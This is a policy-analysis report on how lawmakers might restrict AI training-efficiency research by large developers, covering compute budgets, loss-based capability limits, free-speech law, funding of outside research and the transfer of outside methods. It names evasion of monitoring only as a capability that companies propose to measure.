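**More efficient serving** is hard to separate from more efficient training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing those attempts is the same operation as answering customers, so software that answers customers faster also speeds up training. Suppose the developer's engineers halve the computing needed for each answer, which frees 200,000 chips. A budget would stop the developer from moving those chips into research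 once it reached its cap, but its existing research chips would produce attempts twice as fast. Lawmakers could allow the new software for customers and forbid it in training, though the same engineers usually maintain both systems.

**Bug fixes** raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a mistake in the training code wastes a fifth of the compute, correcting it produces the same model with four-fifths of the operations. That is a 1.25-fold efficiency gain by the usual definition, and the fix may take one line of code. A subject test would forbid ordinary maintenance unless it exempted repairs, but an exemption would invite companies to describe improvements as repairs. The rule could let engineers restore a system to its earlier recorded performance but not exceed it, which would at least give officials a number to check.

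**Synthetic data** is text that one model writes to train another, and producing it looks much like serving customers. Calero would count any computing or paid model access that the company controls and that benefits its research. Dean and Larsen also create a separate category for customer conversations that the company later uses for training, which take 2% of compute in their example, or 40,000 of this developer's chips. Without that category, a company could offer its model below cost to collect conversations for training.

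Safety research often improves capabilities too. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots much more useful to customers. Dean and Larsen would treat work with both effects as capabilities research. That closes a loophole but makes some valuable safety work compete for a limited budget. Westover and Sheffield would exempt narrow safety projects and narrow product development, but they suggest dropping either exemption if officials find it too hard to apply. Calero would give companies with approved safety cases a larger budget. This gives them a reason to invest in safety without anyone having to label each project, but officials would have to judge the safety cases.

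AI agents now do a growing share of research inside these companies, so a rule that mentioned only employees would miss that work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set out to establish how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had unusual access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

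The rule would therefore have to treat the work of agents as the work of the company that runs them. A compute budget does this without a special provision, because an agent's reasoning uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Calero would also count the cost of using other companies' models, so the developer could not avoid its cap by renting a rival's agents. A limit on the number of researchers would restrict little once agents did most of the work. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even rules that never mention compute need audited records of how companies use it, because companies could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

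So far, companies and lawmakers have focused on reporting such work rather than limiting it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two federal bills from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models a company uses internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research.

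### Limiting capability instead

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disagreed about a different kind of limit, on how capable a model may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI under two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), who quotes both principles in a commentary of the same title, considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

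The essay refers to a measure that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed earlier that month. A language model first learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Its loss, also expressed as perplexity, measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

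For efficiency research, a limit on loss has a clear advantage over a compute cap. If a better method lets a company reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the cap allows a more capable model but the limit on loss does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar comment from METR that perplexity is a better basis than compute because much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

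Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies can also alter their loss figures by changing the training mix or the format of the test. A limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

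Kaplan is right that loss would be a poor limit by itself, and the Sonnet figures are hard to dismiss. But Pachocki proposed using it with other measurements, so the two companies mostly disagree about what to add and how much weight to give it. Anthropic suggests adding measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

None of these limits would stop efficiency research. A developer at the permitted level could keep looking for cheaper ways to reach it, and each success would let more companies do the same. If the results leaked or the developer published them, companies outside the agreement could use them to exceed that level.

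### Is AI research protected speech?

In the United States, a restriction on research would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. No court appears to have decided how the amendment applies to AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that it probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because those instruct a machine and convey nothing to a human reader.

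Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a student challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. An appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion, so the case does not bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed courts to consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

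Mark and Scher expect more protection for academic than for commercial research, which favours a rule aimed at companies. But they think a government scheme to classify AI research and restrict its release would be a classic prior restraint, an order that blocks speech in advance. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A paper that makes training 20% cheaper would almost certainly fail that test, because the danger depends on many later steps by other people. Mark and Scher think that requiring companies to get approval before training or releasing a model would be easier to defend, though Congress would have to pass a law giving an agency that power.

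The government's best reply is that running an experiment is conduct. A covered developer could still write about efficiency, criticise the rule and publish what it already knew, but could not use its chips to test new methods. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who burned his draft card, the government may regulate conduct that includes some expression if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. The companies would answer that researchers cannot publish results they were never allowed to obtain. Their argument is strongest against a rule that restricts research by subject and also forbids engineers to write code or circulate designs, and weakest against a limit on total compute.

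### Singling out companies

Courts distrust rules that choose between speakers, even when the rules ignore the subject of the research. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court warned that governments often restrict particular speakers to control what people say. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is closer to a rule on efficiency research. Vermont had barred drug companies from using pharmacy records to market medicines to doctors, while letting others use the same records for purposes such as health research. The Court struck down the law, partly because it disfavoured particular speakers. An efficiency rule that lets a university publish a method but forbids OpenAI to do so is open to the same objection.

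This scrutiny also applies to money and materials. Minnesota once taxed the ink and paper that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large publishers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Minneapolis Star* (1983), both because it singled out the press and because it fell on so few newspapers. Calero's tax would also begin above a threshold and fall on a handful of companies. The comparison works only if computing is to AI research what ink is to a newspaper. A court might well doubt that, since most research computing adjusts or tests software and communicates nothing.

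The government can also cite cases in which the Court allowed laws that singled out companies. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, the Court upheld a law requiring cable operators to carry local television stations, because the law targeted their control over what reached viewers' homes rather than their opinions. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that named one company because of the app's scale and exposure to Chinese control, though it stressed that the ruling was narrow. Congress could similarly say that it chose the largest developers because only they can immediately turn a new method into a dangerous model. The explanation would have to match the rule, and exemptions would make the rule harder to defend. If a compute budget exempts safety research, officials have to examine what each project is about, and the companies can argue that the government is again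 choosing between subjects. A limit on total research compute with no exemptions is probably the easiest to defend, though safety advocates like it least.

### What a licence may require

A developer that wants a licence might have to accept limits it could otherwise refuse. Courts restrict such bargains under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which holds that the government generally may not deny a benefit because someone exercises a constitutional right. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they took American money to fight AIDS. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme.

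An AI licence is harder to turn down than a grant because a company needs it to do its main business, which helps the developers' case. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court also refused to treat speech as less protected merely because the speaker works in a licensed profession. Otherwise, a state could weaken free speech in any field by requiring a licence.

By contrast, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court allowed the government to require companies to hand over valuable research data in order to register a pesticide, provided that they knew the terms in advance and the terms were rationally related to a legitimate aim. That case concerned property rather than speech, but it shows that the government can attach substantial conditions to a permit to sell a hazardous product. A cap on research compute inside the licensed business fits this precedent fairly well, because the government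 grants permission to train powerful models and limits how quickly the holder can improve them. A condition that stopped an engineer from publishing a mathematical proof worked out at home, without company chips, would look much more like the rule the Court rejected in the AIDS case.

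## Outside research paid for or supplied by a covered developer

A covered developer could avoid the limits on its own research by paying someone else to do it. An actor-based rule therefore needs a funding link, a provision that extends the rule to outside research the developer supports. Developers already support a lot of outside work, usually for ordinary reasons such as recruiting students or buying training data, and the rule has to distinguish that work from efficiency research they hire others to do.

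### How developers support outside work

Some companies already fund university research on making training cheaper. UC Merced's *Amazon Funds Research into Making AI More Efficient* (2026) describes awards to two of its professors, among 63 recipients at 41 universities. Dong Li is working on sparse training, which uses only part of a network for each piece of text, and Xiaoyi Lu on faster training of large language models. Both use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The money is unrestricted and comes with cloud credits. Amazon encourages the recipients to publish their results and release their code, so it doesn't own the work. But it chose the proposals, and it assigns each recipient a research contact who will probably learn early which methods work.

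Other support is more general. In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), OpenAI promises $50 million in grants, computing funds and model access to 15 institutions, including a children's hospital and a public library. Students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology can use this support to train their own models. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*, Michigan can buy computing from any provider. Officials who looked only at OpenAI's own machines would therefore miss experiments run on another provider's.

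Companies also pay people directly. Anthropic offers fellows $3,850 a week for four months, or about $65,000, to work on safety projects that match its research priorities. Fellows have Anthropic mentors but mostly use public models and computing resources from outside the company. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. A professor with a joint appointment splits the week between a company and a university, often working on related problems at both.

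Companies fund a minority of academic AI research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledgements of about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because authors don't always acknowledge free computing or model access. However, these figures include funding from many companies that would never need a licence.

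Developers spend far more on commercial suppliers. Barber and Denain interviewed people who build or buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and a program grades the results. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as making a table of revenue by region. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on outside experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. The 2025 figure is twenty times what OpenAI promised the NextGenAI institutions.

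Much of this work affects efficiency. A model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails, so better tasks produce a more capable model with the same computation. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, while most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to buy. Developers have recently moved more of this work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret. If a rule did not cover outside work that they fund, they would have a strong reason to outsource it again.

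Developers and their backers also buy shares in other AI companies. The Information notes that many large companies have invested in AI firms that are also their customers or suppliers. Microsoft committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI, which spends that money on Microsoft's cloud servers. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, in 2025.

### What counts as support

Several American rules tied to federal funding are possible models for a funding link. One is the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in research. The Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?* applies it to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency. Institutions that do such research sign an assurance that they will follow the rule.

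The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) provides the form for that assurance and has changed its definition of support. Its *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* counted "any funding or other support", while OHRP's newer terms refer to "funding or other material support". The word "material" probably excludes trivial favours, but it could mean either substantial or physical, and computing time isn't obviously physical. An AI rule would do better to list the forms of support that count and set a minimum value.

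If any support at all triggered the rule, a laboratory would have to record every free trial and sponsored workshop. A minimum of, say, $50,000 a year would spare researchers that work, but officials would then have to put a dollar value on non-cash support. The obvious measure is the developer's public price, which falls over time. If the price of a given level of capability drops threefold a year, then after two years $50,000 will buy nine times as much model use at that level.

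Model access needs particular care because a capable model can do some of the research itself. A laboratory with free use of a developer's agents may get more help from them than from another doctoral student. But a laboratory that pays the public price gets no subsidy, and a model that anyone can download doesn't favor any particular recipient. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that by 2021, about 3% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, investigated or experimented with the BERT family of language models. Google had released the original BERT free of charge. If a public release counted as support, the rule would cover researchers who had never dealt with the developer.

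### Project, laboratory or institution

Lawmakers also have to decide how much of a recipient's work a payment brings under the rules. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 limits the effect to the funded project. The act lets universities own inventions they make with federal money, but gives the government a free licence to use them. It applies to any invention "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" in work under a federal funding agreement, so it covers an invention that a scientist thought of on private money but first made work under a federal grant.

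The regulations under the Bayh-Dole Act exclude inventions from a separate private project, even a closely related one. The private project may use a federally funded instrument as long as this adds no cost to the federal work. A company that wants exclusive rights therefore has a reason to sponsor a separate project, and the university has to record which project produced what. Those records would be hard to keep in efficiency research, where a student may think of a better data filter while working on a public grant and test it that afternoon with credits from OpenAI. Under a test like Bayh-Dole's, that experiment would bring the filter under the rule.

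Research can continue despite limits on its funding if researchers can replace the money, as happened with embryonic stem cells. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for work on embryonic stem-cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but only for lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with other money. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard created 17 with private funds and published the results in 2004. That year, California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research.

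Laboratories that did both kinds of work could not use any federal money on the newer lines, including federally paid staff time and federally funded equipment such as microscopes. Careful accounting could have met this requirement, but many laboratories bought second sets of equipment to avoid disputes over shared costs, and some marked the two sets with different coloured stickers. In 2007 California's stem-cell agency awarded more than $50 million to build shared laboratories at 17 institutions, largely for work that federal money could not support. President Barack Obama lifted the 2001 limit in March 2009.

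Efficiency research could switch to other funding much more easily. Eight H100s at $2 an hour each cost about $12,000 a month, which an ordinary public grant can cover. Laboratories would not need a second building to keep the funding separate, because cloud accounts already record which jobs were charged to them. A rule based on project-level funding would therefore stop developers from paying for a particular experiment, but the same laboratory could often run it with someone else's money.

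A broader rule would cover everything a laboratory or university does once it accepts support. There is some precedent for this in the Common Rule. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) considers an institution engaged in research whenever it receives a direct award for it, even if another institution's staff do all the work with participants. American institutions could also tick a box on the assurance form to apply the Common Rule to all their research, whoever paid for it.

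Ticking the box gave federal officials authority to investigate privately funded studies (NCURA Magazine, 2024). More than three-quarters of institutions ticked it in the 1990s. According to Relias Media's *Experts*, 51% of the organisations accredited by the main American body for research protection later unticked it, and another 22% applied only the rule's basic part. Institutions that unticked the box could still protect participants under their own policies, with more flexibility and without federal oversight of privately funded studies. The updated form no longer includes the box (CITI Program). Universities would probably resist an equally broad AI rule too.

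A rule that covered whole laboratories would restrict much research that no covered developer supports. Suppose each laboratory has ten projects, and one project in ten, at random, has support from a covered developer. About 65% of laboratories would then have at least one supported project, and the rule would cover all of their work. If the rule covered whole institutions, a grant to digitise a university's library could stop efficiency research in its computer science department.

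The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous and significantly harm society. An institution that takes any federal life-science money must screen all its life-science research and report any privately funded experiments of this kind every year. Lead researchers and other key staff must disclose outside support, including in-kind help they receive indirectly. If a researcher breaks the rules, officials may also hold the employer responsible, and either can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

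The policy cannot stop the privately funded work that it requires institutions to report. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, though not adopting them may count against an institution that later applies for federal funding. It also acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new statute. The policy dates from July 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how much work will move to private funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in a policy from November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, but private laboratories will not, and suppliers that serve only those laboratories have little reason to pay for screening.

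The pathogen policy's combination looks like the best of these designs for AI. The prohibition would apply to the supported project, and the laboratory would report its other efficiency research so that officials could see whether it had moved the work to another account. But this would be harder to enforce for AI than for government-funded research. When the government pays for research, it can attach conditions to the money, and a laboratory that lies to get the money may be committing fraud against it. A covered developer and the laboratory both want the results, so neither has much reason to report a breach. Officials would have to compare the developer's payments with the laboratory's records, and the developer's licence would have to depend on accurate reports.

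### Purpose and control

A rule could instead consider why the developer gave the money. A purpose test would cover a grant for cheaper training but not a gift to a hospital. The test is weak because companies write the descriptions of their own funding. Amazon calls its research awards unrestricted, yet the title of Li's winning proposal begins with "Efficient Sparse Training". Officials would have to read the proposals a company selected as well as the terms of the award.

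Under a control test, officials look at who sets the research agenda, who owns the results and who sees them first. Contracts and emails usually record these facts, so officials don't have to guess at motives. The test works well for commissioned research, but it misses a donor who finds a professor already doing useful work and pays for more of it.

Barber and Denain report that a training environment costs four to five times as much if the buyer wants it exclusively. If the rule covered only exclusive contracts, developers could avoid it by buying the same environments without exclusive rights, at the lower price. The supplier could earn as much by selling to four or five developers, and each improvement would reach more of them. The test should therefore cover work that a supplier does to a developer's specification, even if others can buy it too.

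### A sample clause and four cases

Control and value work better together than separately. A short clause might read:

> A covered developer may not support outside research that this law forbids it to do itself. A developer supports a project if, directly or through another person, it (a) commissions the project, or acquires a right to direct it, own its results or see them before the public does; or (b) gives the project, or the people working on it, more than $50,000 a year in money, computing time, staff time or access to models. Money paid for newly issued shares counts as support for all of a company's projects for three years. Products and services that anyone can obtain on the same terms do not count.

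The duty falls on the developer because a student may not know where a grant or a block of computing time came from.

Suppose a covered developer supports four outside parties. It gives a doctoral student a $60,000 fellowship, and the student chooses to study data filtering. It pays a software firm $400,000 to write a library of kernels, the short programs that tell a chip how to carry out operations such as multiplying tables of numbers. It gives a university laboratory $30,000 of free model access, which the laboratory uses to look for cheaper training methods. It buys a 15% stake in a start-up for $20 million in new shares, and the start-up agrees to send it quarterly research reports.

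| Case | Any support | Over $50,000 to the project | Purpose test | Control test | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Covered | Covered if the stipend counts | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Kernel library | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Free model access | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 15% stake | Covered | Unclear, since the money is for general use | Depends on the start-up's business | Covered if the reports contain unpublished results | Covered for three years |

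The fellowship is awkward because the developer may have awarded it before the student chose a topic. Under the pathogen policy, a researcher whose work turns out to be dangerous must stop at once and notify officials within 24 hours. A student under a similar rule would have to give up either the topic or the income, so the law should at least let payments continue to the end of the academic year. The threshold also means that a developer could give 1,000 students $49,000 each, for a total of $49 million, and clause (b) would cover none of them. A limit on each developer's total spending on small awards would close this gap.

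The clause clearly covers the contract for the kernel library, but the work itself may be legal. A faster kernel often performs the same number of operations in less time. If the law defines efficiency by operations, the developer could write that kernel itself, so it could also pay someone else to write it. If the law counts hours of chip use, the developer could do neither. The software firm could also fund the library itself and sell it to anyone. The developer would then be an ordinary customer, and only the rules on bringing outside results into a covered developer could stop it from using the library.

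The clause does not apply to the laboratory if it receives $30,000 worth of free model access, but it would apply if the laboratory received twice as much. A discount for academics would count as support, because other customers could not get the same price. The developer could avoid this by giving everyone the same free allowance, which would be expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

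The stake is far below the 25% and 50% levels that common ownership tests use, so the start-up would not count as part of the developer. But $20 million could pay for many experiments, and nobody can tell which ones once the money is in the start-up's bank account, so the clause treats a purchase of new shares as support for the whole company. If the developer bought the same 15% from an early employee, the start-up would receive nothing, and the clause would apply only if the developer also gained a right to direct the research or see it early. The three-year period is arbitrary, but tracing each dollar would be worse. Start-ups that work on efficiency would probably turn such investors away, which would hurt those that needed the money most.

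Lawmakers could let most of this support continue by setting a budget for research compute instead of a ban. The developer would count any outside computing it paid for towards its own limit. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Even if the whole $50 million for NextGenAI were spent on computing in a single year, it would be less than 0.3% of that.

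### Money that passes through others

Developers often give money through other organisations. The University of Nebraska Foundation's *Google makes $250,000 gift to NU Foundation for advancement of AI* (2024) records a gift that the foundation received on behalf of a university system. The University at Albany's *Google.org Impact Challenge (GIC)* describes a $30 million programme run by Google's charitable arm, with awards of up to $3 million for work on health, climate and other sciences. Neither is aimed at efficiency research, but the same arrangements could fund it.

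The words "through another person" cover a foundation that passes on a developer's money as instructed. They are harder to apply to a pooled fund. Suppose a developer supplies 30% of a foundation's income, and the foundation chooses to give a laboratory $100,000. If officials attribute 30% of the grant to the developer, it has given $30,000 and stays below the threshold. If they attribute the whole grant to the developer, they also count the other donors' money as the developer's. A sensible compromise would be to count the whole grant when the developer influenced the choice of recipient, and only the developer's share otherwise. Employees and founders can also give their own money, and the clause would not apply to those gifts without evidence that the company arranged them.

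### Effects on universities and outside scrutiny

Some academics would respond by refusing industry support, and how much this hindered their work would depend on what they study. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in 2021, NeurIPS teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. University laboratories produced about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s, but only around 10% in the early 2020s. Groups that study large models would find it hard to manage without a developer's help. The rule is aimed at groups that look for efficiency gains in small experiments, and they could manage more easily. The funding link might therefore reduce developers' influence over academic efficiency research without greatly reducing the amount of it.

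Universities and companies would also work together less. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that teams with both academic and industry researchers were the most likely to write highly cited papers. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for team size and field, so the loss might be smaller than raw citation counts suggest. Purely academic teams produced more novel work, and they could continue that work.

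More seriously, outsiders might examine developers less closely. Researchers who test a company's models for dangerous behaviour often need free or special access to them. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues worried that academics could not scrutinise leading models enough, and recommended structured access and outside audits. The sample clause allows access for safety tests unless the law forbids the developer to do that work itself. But a cautious developer might refuse to give access to any laboratory that also studied efficiency, and could use the rule as an excuse to refuse its critics.

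The developer would also have to read what researchers typed into its models to be sure that a laboratory was not using free access for forbidden experiments. Critics would then have to show their unfinished work to the company they were investigating. A government agency or independent foundation could buy the access and distribute it without telling the developer who was using it. That would protect the researchers, but the developer could no longer check for efficiency experiments, so the agency or foundation would have to do it.

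## Bringing outside results into a covered developer

A covered developer can also benefit from outside research that it never paid for. Its engineers can read a paper, download code or hire the people who wrote it. The transfer provisions determine which of these they may do, and therefore how much unrestricted research can improve the most capable models. A student who invents a better filter for duplicate text can train a small model more cheaply, but the filter improves the best models only when a developer with a very large cluster uses it.

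### The licence-at-scale argument

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of a more efficient method. Under the access effect, more developers can afford a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, every developer gets better performance from the compute it already buys. In the paper's illustration, the largest spender reaches a new capability first and has gone well beyond it by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it.

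Supporters of an actor-based rule can cite the transfer provisions as an answer to leakage. Suppose developers need a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and licensed developers may go up to a cap of 10²⁶. A start-up with a much better method can use it freely on small models. For the method to be used in a run above 10²⁵, the start-up must either get a licence, which makes it a covered developer, or sell the method to a licensed company. In both cases the transfer provisions apply before anyone uses the method in a large run. Lawmakers could then leave most research alone and still control the largest training runs.

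The argument works well for scale-dependent improvements, since a small developer gains little from them and may never discover that they work. It works less well for other methods, because more efficient training allows runs below the threshold to reach capabilities that once required a licensed run. A ban on transfer can prevent licensed developers from using outside methods to build more capable models (the performance effect), but everyone else can still use those methods to reach existing capabilities with less compute (the access effect).

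Unlicensed developers could eventually overtake licensed ones. If outsiders triple training efficiency each year and licensed developers are barred from adopting any of the improvements, a developer training with 10²⁵ operations will match a licensed developer using 10²⁶ after about 2.1 years. Officials could lower the licensing threshold to prevent this, but they would have to keep lowering it and license more companies each time.

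A start-up could also do efficiency research freely for several years and then apply for a licence. If it could keep its methods, it would have an advantage that existing licence holders could not legally match, and investors would fund start-ups for this purpose. The rule would therefore have to treat the start-up's methods as transferred from outside on the day it receives its licence. That is harsh, since the start-up might have to give up the methods that made it competitive.

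### How results get in

The simplest route is a public paper. An engineer reads about the student's filter and writes a new version without contacting, paying or signing a contract with the student. Copying open-source code leaves more evidence, because programmers' tools usually record where files came from and when they changed. If the student keeps the filter secret and sells a licence, the contract describes what the developer received.

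A covered developer that buys a company gets its code, data and staff. The purchased company becomes an affiliate and has to stop its own efficiency research, but lawmakers would need to say whether the new owner may use its existing results. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and code. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. A covered developer that bought such a platform would have outsiders' new methods on its own servers, so the rule would have to distinguish storing a method from using it.

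Engineers at a covered developer might also think of the same filter independently. The rule forbids them to develop it, but if they may use anything public, they could do the work quietly, wait for someone to publish a similar idea and then cite the paper. They could also suggest the idea to a friendly professor. To catch this, officials would need to compare the dates of the developer's experiments with the date of publication.

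### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Since 2024, large technology companies have often taken over a start-up's work by hiring its best engineers and paying to license its technology, without buying the start-up itself. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that the start-up remains a separate legal entity and the larger company acquires few or none of its shares. The companies therefore avoid the notification and waiting period that American law requires for large mergers.

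For example, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Poolside, a start-up that built coding models, used this software to build them. Nvidia also invested $1 billion in Poolside and offered jobs to 109 of its employees. A month earlier, Poolside's chief executive had said the company had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers. The three founders are staying at Poolside, which can license the same software to others.

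Poolside's history supports the licence-at-scale argument. It told its investors that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 advanced Nvidia chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. It believed it could have rivalled the leading models with 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips, but that the following year's leading models would need a cluster far more than ten times as large. Its know-how then went to a company with much better access to chips. Nvidia also builds its own open models, though whether it would count as a covered developer depends on the trigger lawmakers choose.

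Nvidia had made a larger deal of this kind in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running models. It took a non-exclusive licence and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. The Next Web gives the price as $20 billion, while *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives $17 billion. Groq continued under new leadership and has since raised more money. In May 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license technology from Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

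Antitrust officials have found these arrangements hard to classify. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia designed the Groq deal to avoid review. Antitrust law usually looks for a change of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026). A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner said the agency can investigate such deals even when the companies have not notified it (Bloomberg Law, *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws*, 2026). But the FTC may hear about them only after they close, according to an interview with its chairman (MLex, 2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) have urged both agencies to review the deals as they would mergers.

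A transfer rule should not rely on merger filings, because deals too small to require one can still matter. The notification threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, so the Contextual deal would have fallen below it even as an outright purchase, and twenty researchers are plenty for efficiency work.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has used a more suitable test. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats this as a merger. The test was whether the people and assets that moved allowed Inflection's earlier activities to continue at Microsoft. The CMA concluded that "acquiring a team with relevant know-how – even without further assets" may be enough, partly because AI technology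 soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. It still cleared the deal, because Inflection had been a weak competitor. A research rule could use the same test, but not the same reason for clearing a deal, because a company with few customers may still have an excellent training method.

A rule covering only the licences would miss much of what these buyers want. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence from Character.AI and the return of Noam Shazeer, a well-known AI researcher. People working on AI at Google said they did not know what the company would do with the licensed technology. Hutchinson thinks such a licence serves largely to compensate investors, who might otherwise sue the start-up's directors for letting its most valuable people go. Forbidding the licence could therefore still discourage the deals by removing an accepted way to pay investors, but it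 would not stop engineers from leaving one at a time.

### Four possible rules

Lawmakers could let covered developers use anything public, make them wait for a period after publication, limit them to a list of approved methods, or freeze their methods at a set date. The table compares how each rule would affect a training run at a fixed cap. It assumes that covered developers do no efficiency research of their own and that outsiders publish enough improvements to triple efficiency each year, which is a high estimate.

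| Rule | What covered developers may use | Effective compute of a run at the cap after five years | What officials must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Anything public | 243 times the original | Whether a result was public when the developer adopted it |
| Two-year wait | Anything public for two years | 27 times | When each result became public |
| Approved list | Methods that officials have approved | Depends on their approvals | What counts as a method, and which ones to approve |
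| Freeze | Methods public before the set date | No change | What counts as a method, and how old each one is |

**Free use** is the easiest rule to follow, but it leaves covered developers dependent on what others choose to publish. They would also have trouble using published methods, because engineers have to test and adjust a method at larger scale before they risk an expensive run on it. If the rule forbids those tests, free use is much less useful than the table suggests. If the rule allows them, a developer can describe a good deal of original research as testing someone else's paper. Lawmakers could give such tests a small, separate compute budget.

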